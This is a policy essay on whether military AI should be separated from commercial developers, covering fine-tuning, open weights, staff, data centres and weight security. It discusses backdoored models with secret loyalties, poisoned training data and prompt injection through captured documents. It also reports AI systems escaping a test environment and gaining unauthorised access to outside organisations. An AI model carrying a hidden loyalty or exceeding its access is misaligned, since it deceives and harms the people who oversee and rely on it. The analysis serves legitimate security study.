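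### What could replace the lost checks

Congress could put Anthropic's two limits, or its own versions of them, into law. A statute would cover the military institution and every company that supplied it, so an official couldn't avoid a refusal by changing suppliers. It would also answer the democratic objection, since elected legislators would have set the limits.

Someone outside the chain of command would then have to see how the military uses its models. Claude Gov's monitor shows that some of the technology for this exists. A military institution could keep similar records that its own staff can't alter, and send the worrying ones to an inspector general or a court whose judges have security clearances.

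The institution shouldn't be the only tester of its own models. A separate government laboratory could also test each model and have the legal power to delay its deployment. Legislators could approve a short list of orders that every military model must refuse, just as soldiers must disobey plainly unlawful orders. The laboratory could then try to get each model to carry out those orders. Because the Pentagon worries about refusals in combat, the list would have to be narrow, and the laboratory would also have to test for mistaken refusals.

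An annual unclassified report on new autonomous weapons, waived reviews and known violations would help, and so would a safe way for engineers to take classified concerns to congressional committees. Neither would replace a company's freedom to complain in public, and both depend on officials who are willing to use them. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025, and legislators from a president's own party may not want to investigate him.

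Secret oversight has failed before, and companies also failed to act as a check. For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Members of Congress received briefings on the programme, and a secret court repeatedly approved it. The phone companies handed over the records, and by 2013 none that had received a bulk order had challenged it in that court. That year Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents about the programme to journalists. In 2015, after hearing the matter in public, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

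## Research, models and staff that pass between the two

A military institution with its own budget and chain of command can still depend on commercial developers for much of what it knows. It may build on a company's model, download a company's published weights, test commercial models before their release to customers, or hire the engineers who made them. Each can bring in expertise, but also a flaw or a hidden loyalty from the commercial side.

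### One model's path into the military

Suppose a company trains a base model and a military institution adapts it for intelligence analysts. The military gets everything the model has learned, including languages, programming and chemistry, along with its mistakes and blind spots. If someone at the company trained a secret loyalty into the model, the military, which did not observe the training, gets that too.

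A company that supplies a model to the military can host it or hand over the weights. If the company hosts the model, its refusals and classifiers can stay in place, and the military can study the model only by sending requests and reading the answers. With the weights, the military can also examine them directly and remove the company's safeguards. A secret loyalty trained into the model is much harder to remove, because nobody in the military knows what to look for.

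The military then fine-tunes the model on its own data. In early 2026, models on classified networks could process secret documents but could not be trained on them. That March, according to the AI news site The Decoder, the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. The Pentagon would first evaluate the models using unclassified data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that copies of the models would be trained in a data centre approved for classified projects.

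A common method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), illustrates how much of the original model survives. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix *W* alone and adds a correction, which it makes by multiplying two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 5,000 by 5,000, it holds 25 million numbers. If *B* is 5,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 5,000, training adjusts only 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many. The military's model is then the company's model plus a small correction. Other methods adjust every weight, but they start from the weights the company trained.

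Fine-tuning changes a model in response to its errors on the training examples. Suppose a model secretly favours one person, but only when a certain phrase appears. If none of the military's examples contain the phrase, the loyalty causes no errors for the training to correct. It might still disappear by accident, but the military couldn't count on that.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly fine-tuning a model for one setting can also make it worse in others, even ones its original training covered. A targeting model trained on many landscapes might fail in the tropics if its developers had fine-tuned and tested it only in temperate Europe.

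Training on classified data would also put secrets into a model's weights, which OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* describes as a new security risk. A network can check a user's clearance before opening a document, but it can't easily do the same for a fact the model has learned from many reports. The model's output might reveal to one analyst something that only another is allowed to know.

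By the time the model is in use, what each group can inspect depends on how the military got it:

| Stage | The company can inspect | The military can inspect | Outside researchers can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model in training | Data, code and weights | Whatever the company discloses | Whatever the company publishes |
| Company hosts the model on a classified network | Weights, and some traffic if contracts and clearances allow | Requests and answers | A public version, if there is one |
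| Military holds the weights | Its own original copy | Weights, requests and answers, but usually not the original training data | A public version, or the same weights if the company published them |
| Military has fine-tuned the weights on classified data | The new version, but only through cleared staff | Everything added since the transfer | The original at most |

When a military fine-tunes a company's model, neither institution has the model's full training history. If the model behaves strangely, the military can examine it closely but may not have the original data that would explain why. The company has that data but may never hear about the problem. Tracing the fault would require letting cleared company engineers into the military institution or military inspectors into the company, and either arrangement would make the two less separate.

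### *Mind the Gap* and the case for insulation

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that armed forces may need to insulate their systems from commercial foundation models. They think the policy debate has focused too much on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They are more concerned that militaries already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, finding targets and reconnaissance.

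Khlaaf and colleagues first argue that a commercial model can connect consumer data to surveillance systems and target lists. Companies train models on personal information that they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Records that help an advertiser find customers can also help an army find a person. The model retains some of this information, and Khlaaf and colleagues say no method reliably removes it or keeps users from extracting it. Both friendly and hostile militaries can use such a model.

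The paper's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used to select and track targets in Gaza. These relied on personal data and contributed to many civilian deaths. But they weren't foundation models, as the paper acknowledges, so they show that a military can turn personal data into target lists without a commercial model. A separate military laboratory could buy the same records from the same brokers, so insulating the military from commercial AI development would do little to protect the people in those records. Keeping personal data out of commercial training sets, which the paper also recommends, would protect them more, at least from foreign armies that use the public models.

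The second argument is that commercial models give attackers more ways into military systems. Anyone can practise attacks on the public version of a model. An attack that works there may also work on a military version with the same base, despite its extra training and guardrails. An air-gapped network keeps strangers from typing requests into the military version, but an enemy can still write instructions into the intercepted messages and captured documents that an intelligence model reads.

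Keeping a model's weights secret still makes misuse harder. The paper goes too far when it calls the debate about publishing weights futile because attackers can extract a model through its answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the studies it cites, covers extracting only part of a model, which is much less useful than the whole. Attackers can also train their own model on another model's answers, but this produces only an imitation.

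The paper's most important argument for separate models is traceability. Engineers who build military and safety-critical systems document every component and its origin so they can detect tampering. Nobody can do this for a model trained on a large part of the web. An attacker might buy an expired domain that a training set still links to and put poisoned examples there. The people a company pays to grade a model's answers could also give bad scores on purpose, and a military buyer usually doesn't know who they are.

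A military institution that trained its own general-purpose model would also need an enormous amount of text. If it downloaded the same web pages, it would get the same poisoned examples. If it used only material it could trace, its model would probably be much weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data through its answers. They recommend that governments find out whether such models are feasible. They also say that narrow models can do better than general ones at a given task, which makes their case much stronger for a system that recognises ships in satellite images than for an assistant that must answer any question an officer asks.

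The US Navy's chief information officer once said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases", but the Pentagon has since adopted them. Its switch from Claude to other companies' models probably didn't solve the traceability problem, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than those models.

There is no publicly known case of an enemy using a poisoned commercial model against the American military. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would do nothing until its maker needed it, and a military that found one would have good reasons to keep it secret.

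### ChatBIT and published weights

A ban on companies selling models to the military would not cover models that anyone can download. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes how six researchers built a military model called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, a model family that Meta publishes. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to inform operational decisions.

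Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage. The company called the Chinese army's use of its models unauthorised but could do little more, because the researchers had their own copy. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, calls such licence terms "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, makes the same point by comparing Llama with closed models such as GPT-4, whose developers control access.

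ChatBIT's abilities are less certain than its origin. Its makers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, on military questions. According to Cheung, they used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of a reference answer. A wrong answer can still score well on these. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and its makers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

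The researchers used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". The version of Llama they used had learned from about a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Even if each record were 1,000 tokens long, the military records would total 100 million tokens, or 0.01% as much. Pineau concluded that the researchers might not have achieved much. The same figures imply that nearly everything ChatBIT could do came from Meta, which is why it mattered that Meta couldn't enforce its licence.

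Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a large defence company, also used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming in simulated air combat. The reward score for its strategies rose by about 25% to 31%, though a simulation is weak evidence about real combat. Chinese police researchers studied Llama-based tools that would summarise incidents and search social media posts and crime records. This work could be more relevant to misuse, because tools that sort crime reports can also sort reports about dissidents.

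The American company Scale AI has built on the same family of models. It made Defense Llama for command, targeting and reports, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it in the same table as ChatBIT. Rival militaries can therefore inherit some of the same skills and flaws from one commercial developer.

Two suppliers in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, NVIDIA and Reflection, also make open models. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, designed for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Reflection had not yet released a model. Emil Michael wanted an "American alternative" to China's open models, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*.

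NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models are safer because users can inspect them. He has a commercial interest in the argument, but it has some force because outside researchers with the weights can look inside a model, which a black-box audit doesn't allow. If the Pentagon adapts a published model, it can keep its fine-tuning secret, but a foreign intelligence service can still download the base model and search it for weaknesses before American soldiers use the military version.

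A state could reduce military use of published model weights by stopping companies from publishing them. That would also deprive universities and small companies of useful models, and it would not recall the copies people already have.

### What comes back to commercial products

Government tests can change the models the public uses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the US Commerce Department, examines commercial models for national security risks. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

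Experts from other parts of the government may join these tests, some of which can take place in classified settings. The agreements are also meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements". An intelligence officer's knowledge of how attackers work could therefore help a company write a better classifier for its public chatbot, even if the company never learned where it came from. NIST gives no examples, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

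Staff can also bring methods from military work back to commercial products. Suppose an engineer with a security clearance helps the military train a model to combine information about one person from many reports. The engineer could use the same technique in a commercial product without copying any classified documents. The product might help a bank investigate fraud, or help a stalker find someone who has moved house. OpenAI's promise not to train its public models on data from its unclassified military service would not prevent this.

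Complete separation would stop some of these exchanges, including useful ones. For example, a military laboratory might find a weakness in a commercial base model that it had adapted. Telling the company would let it protect its customers, but keeping quiet might let the laboratory's intelligence service exploit the weakness against foreigners who used the same model. A company under contract is more likely to hear about the weakness, because its own engineers may be working with the laboratory.

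### Government access before release

Since the summer of 2026, the US government has also had a formal way to access unreleased commercial models under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June.

The order required officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting civilian and military officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether a model in development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together. The order rules out any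 mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

Trump's AI executive order seeks 30 days of government access to frontier models, which press reports often describe as a period before public release. The order's wording allows a longer gap, because trusted partners get access next and the public may wait weeks after that. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

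Officials finished the framework around the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the measuring process but not the framework, which the administration has still kept private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement and that only a handful of them were in the briefing. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, a few days later, no participant had publicly described a final agreement.

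Detailed tests of hacking ability could help hackers improve their own models, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret. But Campus Technology points out that secrecy prevents customers, researchers and smaller developers from checking whether officials apply the rules consistently. Few people would know if an official was lenient with a favoured company or helped choose trusted partners for political reasons.

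The stated purpose is defensive. With early access, officials can look for flaws in government networks before criminals get a similar tool. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes, and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools. These measures could reduce misuse by outsiders.

They could also increase the risk of misuse by officials. For several weeks, a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software might be available only to its developer and the government. The NSA both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, and a list of unrepaired flaws is useful for both. The order calls for limits on how the government may use its access, but the public can't read them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites this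 privileged access as one reason for stronger oversight of how governments use AI.

Creating a separate military institution would not close this route, because the access does not depend on a defence contract.

### Staff on both sides

People carry knowledge between the institutions even when models and data stay where they are. Company staff with security clearances can't discuss classified work with uncleared colleagues. Under the plan to train models on secret data, a small group of cleared engineers would know both how the company made a model and what military data it was trained on. OpenAI's contract provides for its engineers to work at combatant commands, which puts some of its staff in a similar position.

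The US Army has made technology executives part-time officers. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named the first four members of a new reserve unit, all lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief then advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted senior people who could serve "without leaving their careers".

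In June 2026 the U.S. Army's Executive Innovation Corps added Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. According to the Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), recruiting officers for the corps now takes about six months, down from more than 18.

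DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that the detachment's first four executives helped the Army place software developers in operational units, identify critical supply chains for munitions, and adapt self-driving car technology for robots in the air and at sea. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said soldiers respond differently to an adviser in uniform. The Army hasn't published enough about the executives' work for outsiders to judge how much it gained from it.

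#### Conflicts of interest

The Next Web reports that the members' companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts. According to MeriTalk, a political action committee called Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general in July 2025 to investigate possible conflicts of interest. The committee pointed out that the executives had kept their industry jobs.

The Army told DefenseScoop in 2026 that members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests. They file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from choosing vendors. Miller said that Sankar, for example, may not deal with AI programmes as a reservist but has advised the Army on managing talent.

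Conflict-of-interest rules address the danger that an executive will steer a contract to his own company, but they are weaker against general advice. *Letter from Senator Warren to Mike Obadal on ethics commitments* asked Obadal, a nominee for a Pentagon post, to sell his shares in Anduril, a weapons company. Warren argued that recusal alone would not be enough, partly because some Army work that affected the company might fall outside the narrow legal definition of a "particular matter". For example, advice that the Army should buy many more autonomous drones could enrich several suppliers without mentioning any of them.

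Recusal also can't make people forget what they have learned. An executive who spends a week with an Army unit will know what it is short of when he decides what his company should build next. No one has made a decision about a contract, but the company may have an advantage over its competitors.

#### Expertise and loyalty

Without experienced staff, a military institution might not recognise a dangerous model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that militaries around the world worry about their lack of AI expertise. Someone who had trained the public version of a model could notice that the military version no longer refused to help track journalists, and would understand that the change was deliberate.

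Such people might also refuse to help. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented a worse outcome. If AI takes over much of the work of officers and officials, the engineers who maintain it could be among the few people still able to refuse. Engineers with a good chance of finding another job are better placed to refuse. Forethought also suggests that researchers at AI companies make individual pledges not to work on certain uses, since their employers can't easily replace them. The idea comes from the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by people who had worked on the atomic bomb.

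The hope of another job can also discourage people from reporting problems. An official who expects to join OpenAI in two years may not want to report a serious flaw in its model. Friendships between staff at the two institutions could help plotters as well as whistleblowers.

Rules about model weights don't cover what people remember. An engineer can leave every file behind and still know which training methods worked, which failed, and where a model is likely to break. This kind of knowledge also crosses borders. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Pomfret and Pang that China's best AI scientists collaborate too much with America's for anyone to keep them out of new developments. A state that separated its military and commercial AI institutions would face the same problem on a smaller scale, since their staff would often have attended the same universities.

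### Bans, cooling-off periods and disclosure

The strictest rule would forbid anyone from working on both commercial and military frontier models, even at different times. This would make it harder for plotters to find each other and would keep recent commercial secrets out of the military. But most people who know how to train a frontier model learned at a company, so the military institution would have to start with beginners. It would also struggle to inspect a commercial developer's model for secret loyalties. A narrower ban on holding both jobs at once would have much smaller drawbacks. It would end Detachment 201 in its present form, but the Army could still hire the same executives if they resigned from their companies and sold their shares.

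A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between military and commercial work. American law already restricts how former officials may represent companies before their old agencies, but it doesn't generally stop them from working for a supplier. Waiting helps most with information that goes out of date, and it may not weaken loyalty to old colleagues at all. Suppose, for illustration, that knowledge of a developer's current methods loses half its value every six months. A quarter of the value would remain after one year, and about 6% after two. But in a field that changes this quickly, the wait also makes the person's expertise less useful to the new employer.

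Disclosure rules would let people move freely between military and commercial work but require them to report past employers, shares and job offers. This is cheap, and inspectors could use the reports to decide whose decisions to check. Some military posts are secret, so an inspector general or a legislative committee would have to hold the records for those posts. However, conspirators won't report their plans, and reporting a conflict of interest doesn't stop it from affecting someone's judgement.

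Rules for staff make most sense if they depend on each person's role. Everyone who works on military AI could disclose their interests. Officials who choose suppliers or test their models could also face a cooling-off period, because they have the most to offer a future employer. Nobody should approve a military model while owning shares in the company that made the base model.

For the most sensitive decisions, the military could adapt the two-person rule from nuclear security by requiring approval from two people who have never worked for the same developer. That would make it harder for a group of former colleagues to approve a disloyal model. However, so few companies train frontier models that the military might have trouble finding enough qualified pairs.

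## Computing and security that both institutions depend on

A military institution could hire its own researchers and train its own models but still run them in an Amazon data center. The Pentagon buys computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

Ordinary cloud customers share machines, and software keeps their data apart. For classified work, a cloud company provides separate machines on a separate network and lets only staff with security clearances work on them. The company still buys the chips, replaces the ones that fail and maintains much of the software that the military's programs run on.

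Anyone with physical control of a computer may be able to read what is in its memory. Chip makers offer a partial defence called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) report in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that, as of March 2026, the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depended on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs weren't intended to stop physical attacks on the machine. The military therefore still has to trust whoever runs the building.

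### Three ways to house military AI

The cheapest arrangement is for a military to rent an isolated section of a commercial data centre. The company owns everything and can stop serving the military, as Microsoft did in autumn 2025 with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The unit had reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI model.

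Microsoft acted only after the Guardian reported on the surveillance, and said it had checked its own business records without reading the unit's files. A cloud company can therefore cut off a customer without seeing much of what the customer does, but it may depend on outside reporting to know when to do so. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the surveillance continued with a different supplier.

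A company can also run machines on a government site. Amazon makes self-contained data centres for the Pentagon to use in places with little infrastructure. This helps with operations abroad, because a distant data centre may respond too slowly for urgent military work. American rules also require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States unless it is on Pentagon premises or an official authorises an exception.

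In the most separate arrangement, the state owns the building and the machines. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents and operational plans in its own Defense Integrated Data Center. According to Just Security, this separation kept a North Korean attack on the centre from affecting civilian data or services. However, a lawmaker said in 2017 that the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of military documents, including wartime plans.

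| Arrangement | Who can see usage | Who can cut off supply | Who gets priority when chips are short | Cost of duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated section of a commercial centre | The military sees requests and answers; the company sees how much computing the section uses | The company, subject to its contract | Depends on the contract, unless the government orders otherwise | Lowest: separate machines, but a shared building and power supply |
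| Commercial operator on a government site | The military, and to some extent the operator's cleared staff | The company can stop repairs and updates, but the military controls the site | The military, for machines already there | Higher: separate machines, buildings and guards |
| State-owned centre | The state | Chip makers can refuse new chips, but existing ones keep working | The military, for chips it owns | Highest: the state pays for everything, including idle machines |

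A state that owns a data centre still depends on chip makers. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, can run OpenAI's models on its supercomputer, Venado. Venado uses about 2,500 NVIDIA processors that each combine a CPU and a GPU, whereas the largest commercial data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips.

If there aren't enough new chips, the government may be able to get them first. The Defense Production Act, the law that the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, has long let officials give defence orders a priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill them before ordinary orders. A military institution could use this power to equip its own centre, making commercial developers wait longer for the same chips.

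### The price of a second data centre

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was xAI's Colossus 2, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. At full power, it would use about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes.

NVIDIA's Jensen Huang estimated in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for NVIDIA products. At that price, a military copy of Colossus 2 would cost roughly $47–57 billion. The Pentagon's four AI contracts of July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, less than 2% of that cost.

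The military wouldn't need a very large computing facility unless it wanted to train frontier models from scratch. Fine-tuning a commercial base model takes far less computing, and so does running one for a few hundred analysts. The cost of separate computing therefore depends heavily on whether the military also wants separate models.

A separate centre would also be partly idle much of the time. If, for illustration, the military needed 100 megawatts of computing in peacetime and 400 in a crisis, a centre built for the crisis would leave three-quarters of its machines idle most of the time. A commercial cloud can rent spare machines to other customers and take them back when the military needs them, but it can't do this with machines sealed inside a classified section, so isolation reduces efficiency even in a shared building.

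### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Civilians who rely on a shared data centre can suffer if an enemy attacks it. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged, possibly by a nearby strike. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that the facilities had supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities".

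Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that can cover for one another. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. A customer with a backup in a neighbouring zone could lose both copies. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, says that later Iranian attacks did further damage in Bahrain, and that American and Israeli forces reportedly struck at least two data centres in Tehran.

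The laws of war divide all objects into military objectives, which an army may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. A data centre is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

Amazon has contracts with the Pentagon, but an Amazon building is a lawful target only if that particular building serves the military or is going to. A data centre that processes intelligence or runs a targeting model would usually qualify, while one that stores personnel records for park rangers would not. A centre that once trained a military model but now serves only online shops would not qualify either, because destroying it would not affect the enemy's operations.

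An attacker must also establish all this before firing. According to Iranian state television, the Revolutionary Guard struck the centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, which reverses the required order. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

Nobody has publicly shown that any military used these centres. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026), the arms researcher Vincent Boulanin judges it very likely that the infrastructure was purely civilian and the attack unlawful. According to Just Security, the strikes were unlawful if the centres had no military use, but there is too little public evidence for a definite verdict.

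A data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians may be a legitimate target, as UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* warns. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must then weigh damage to the civilian servers inside. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker need not, because the whole of an indivisible building becomes a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that damage and take feasible steps to reduce it, for example by using a cyberattack instead of a bomb.

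Both sides agree that an attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, such as those of patients whose hospital loses a critical system. The rule doesn't cover inconvenience, such as being unable to order food, even when it affects millions of people.

Isolating military work in its own section of a data centre protects military secrets from other customers, but a drone strike on the building could still harm those customers. States are supposed to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians, and the surest one is to keep military work out of civilian data centres. If that is impractical, they can at least avoid putting it alongside medical or banking data. The deaths and outages a strike could cause are a reason to separate computing even if having separate developers wouldn't reduce misuse. They don't count in the comparison of expected harm from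 misuse because they aren't misuse of AI.

### RAND's five security levels

A military data centre might also be better protected against theft. In a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack. They range from opportunistic crime to operations that only a well-resourced state could carry out.

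Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber units | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
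| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The budgets grow so quickly because a state can do things a criminal can't, such as tampering with hardware before delivery or spending decades building secret access to telephone networks. It may also have expertise years ahead of anything public.

Thiergart and colleagues describe what SL5 might require. The weights would sit in an enclave inside a network with no outside connections, and every program in the enclave would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it could run. Access to the most sensitive areas would require two people. The buildings would follow much of the government's standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals.

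A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave would help even if those measures failed. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the connection carried 100 kilobits a second, a thief who controlled every computer inside would still need about two and a half years to send the weights out. Ordinary text answers would pass easily. The same limit would make it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange huge files, which staff might have to carry between buildings on encrypted drives.

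No leading developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its security against RAND's scale. Almost certainly, none of them meets SL5 in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and they had help from security executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, who would presumably know if their companies had already reached it.

The companies' own statements suggest a security level nearer the middle. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim they would stop sophisticated state operations aimed specifically at the company. That aim roughly matches SL3, but the statement does not prove that Anthropic achieved it.

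In the summer of 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. These were attacks on outsiders rather than thefts of weights, but they are not reassuring, because a test environment that can reach another company's computers is far less isolated than a network with no outside connections.

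### Does a second institution make theft easier?

A simple argument against a second institution is that it gives thieves another target. The reply is that a state can guard its copy better because it has counterintelligence officers and the legal power to investigate staff in depth. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting for companies. They call this the strongest feasible private version of government clearances but are unsure whether it is enough for SL5.

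Both arguments can be right, depending on whether the military's copy is an extra one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 10% chance of stealing a model from a company and a 2% chance of stealing it from the military. If both have the same model, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 11.8%. The military's copy therefore makes theft slightly more likely, even though it is very well guarded. If the model exists only inside the military, the chance falls to 2%. A failure in a security system that both rely on would narrow that advantage, as in the earlier shared-failure calculation.

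The state can reduce theft by keeping a dangerous model out of companies, but not by taking a copy of a model that a company still holds. This limits the benefit for models that could be used in cyberattacks, because companies already have highly capable ones. The benefit could be much larger for a model fine-tuned on classified weapons research.

A military institution would have another advantage because it doesn't have to sell the public access to its models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA and other agencies have warned about distillation, in which Chinese companies collect an American model's outputs and use them to train another model, without needing to steal any weights. A foreign company can buy access to a commercial chatbot far more easily than to a model on an air-gapped military network.

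Separation does less to protect knowledge of how to build models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so nobody can keep it all in one enclave. Someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation, or learn it from a glance at a screen. If the military trains its own frontier models, many more people will have some of this knowledge, and a foreign intelligence service can try to recruit any of them.

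#### The security argument for one project

In a Forethought comparison of one Western AGI project with several, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more secure against theft, other things being equal. It would have fewer security systems and perhaps fewer models to defend. It would also be richer than any one of several projects and probably close enough to the government to get its best protection.

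They then give reasons why a single project might not be more secure. It would be such a valuable target that China might attack it earlier and try much harder, leaving it less time to prepare. If it employed more people in more buildings than all the separate projects combined, thieves might even have more ways in. The government could also help several companies reach a high standard of security, or require them to pay for it themselves, and better technology might make that cheaper.

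One paper on centralising AI development concludes that weights would be harder to steal from a single project but that rivals would have more reason to try, and it leaves open which effect is larger. In its view, centralisation is more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive. This distinction is useful for assessing misuse because a criminal group and a foreign army would pose quite different dangers with a stolen model.

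Running a military laboratory alongside several companies would bring little of the benefit that Hadshar and Davidson see in a single project. The companies would still have to defend all their security systems, and the state would have to defend its own as well. The laboratory might also make the companies less secure if it hired away their best security engineers.

### Security assistance and government leverage

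Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the U.S. government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. A company probably could not stop a billion-dollar foreign operation by itself. But relying on the state for protection gives the state leverage over the company, because the state can withhold that protection.

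If SL5 turns out to require government security clearances, officials will be able to decide who may work with a company's best model. They could deny clearances to honest applicants they dislike, or make them wait for months. Past cooperation gives a company little protection, since Anthropic already had its top-secret clearance when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

The White House's work with developers in 2026 also combines security help with access and pressure. Under its June executive order, companies can choose whether to give the government early access, but they have no say in whether the NSA uses its classified test to label their models "covered". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that a company can neither see nor contest the test (Breaking Defense, 2026). Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

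A company can legally release a model despite the label, but the label could still hurt its business. A bank might hesitate to buy a model that the NSA considered dangerous, and a company that refused early access might expect trouble with its next government contract. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that technology companies were proposing safety measures to keep federal contracts coming. A company trying to keep those contracts isn't entirely free to refuse early access.

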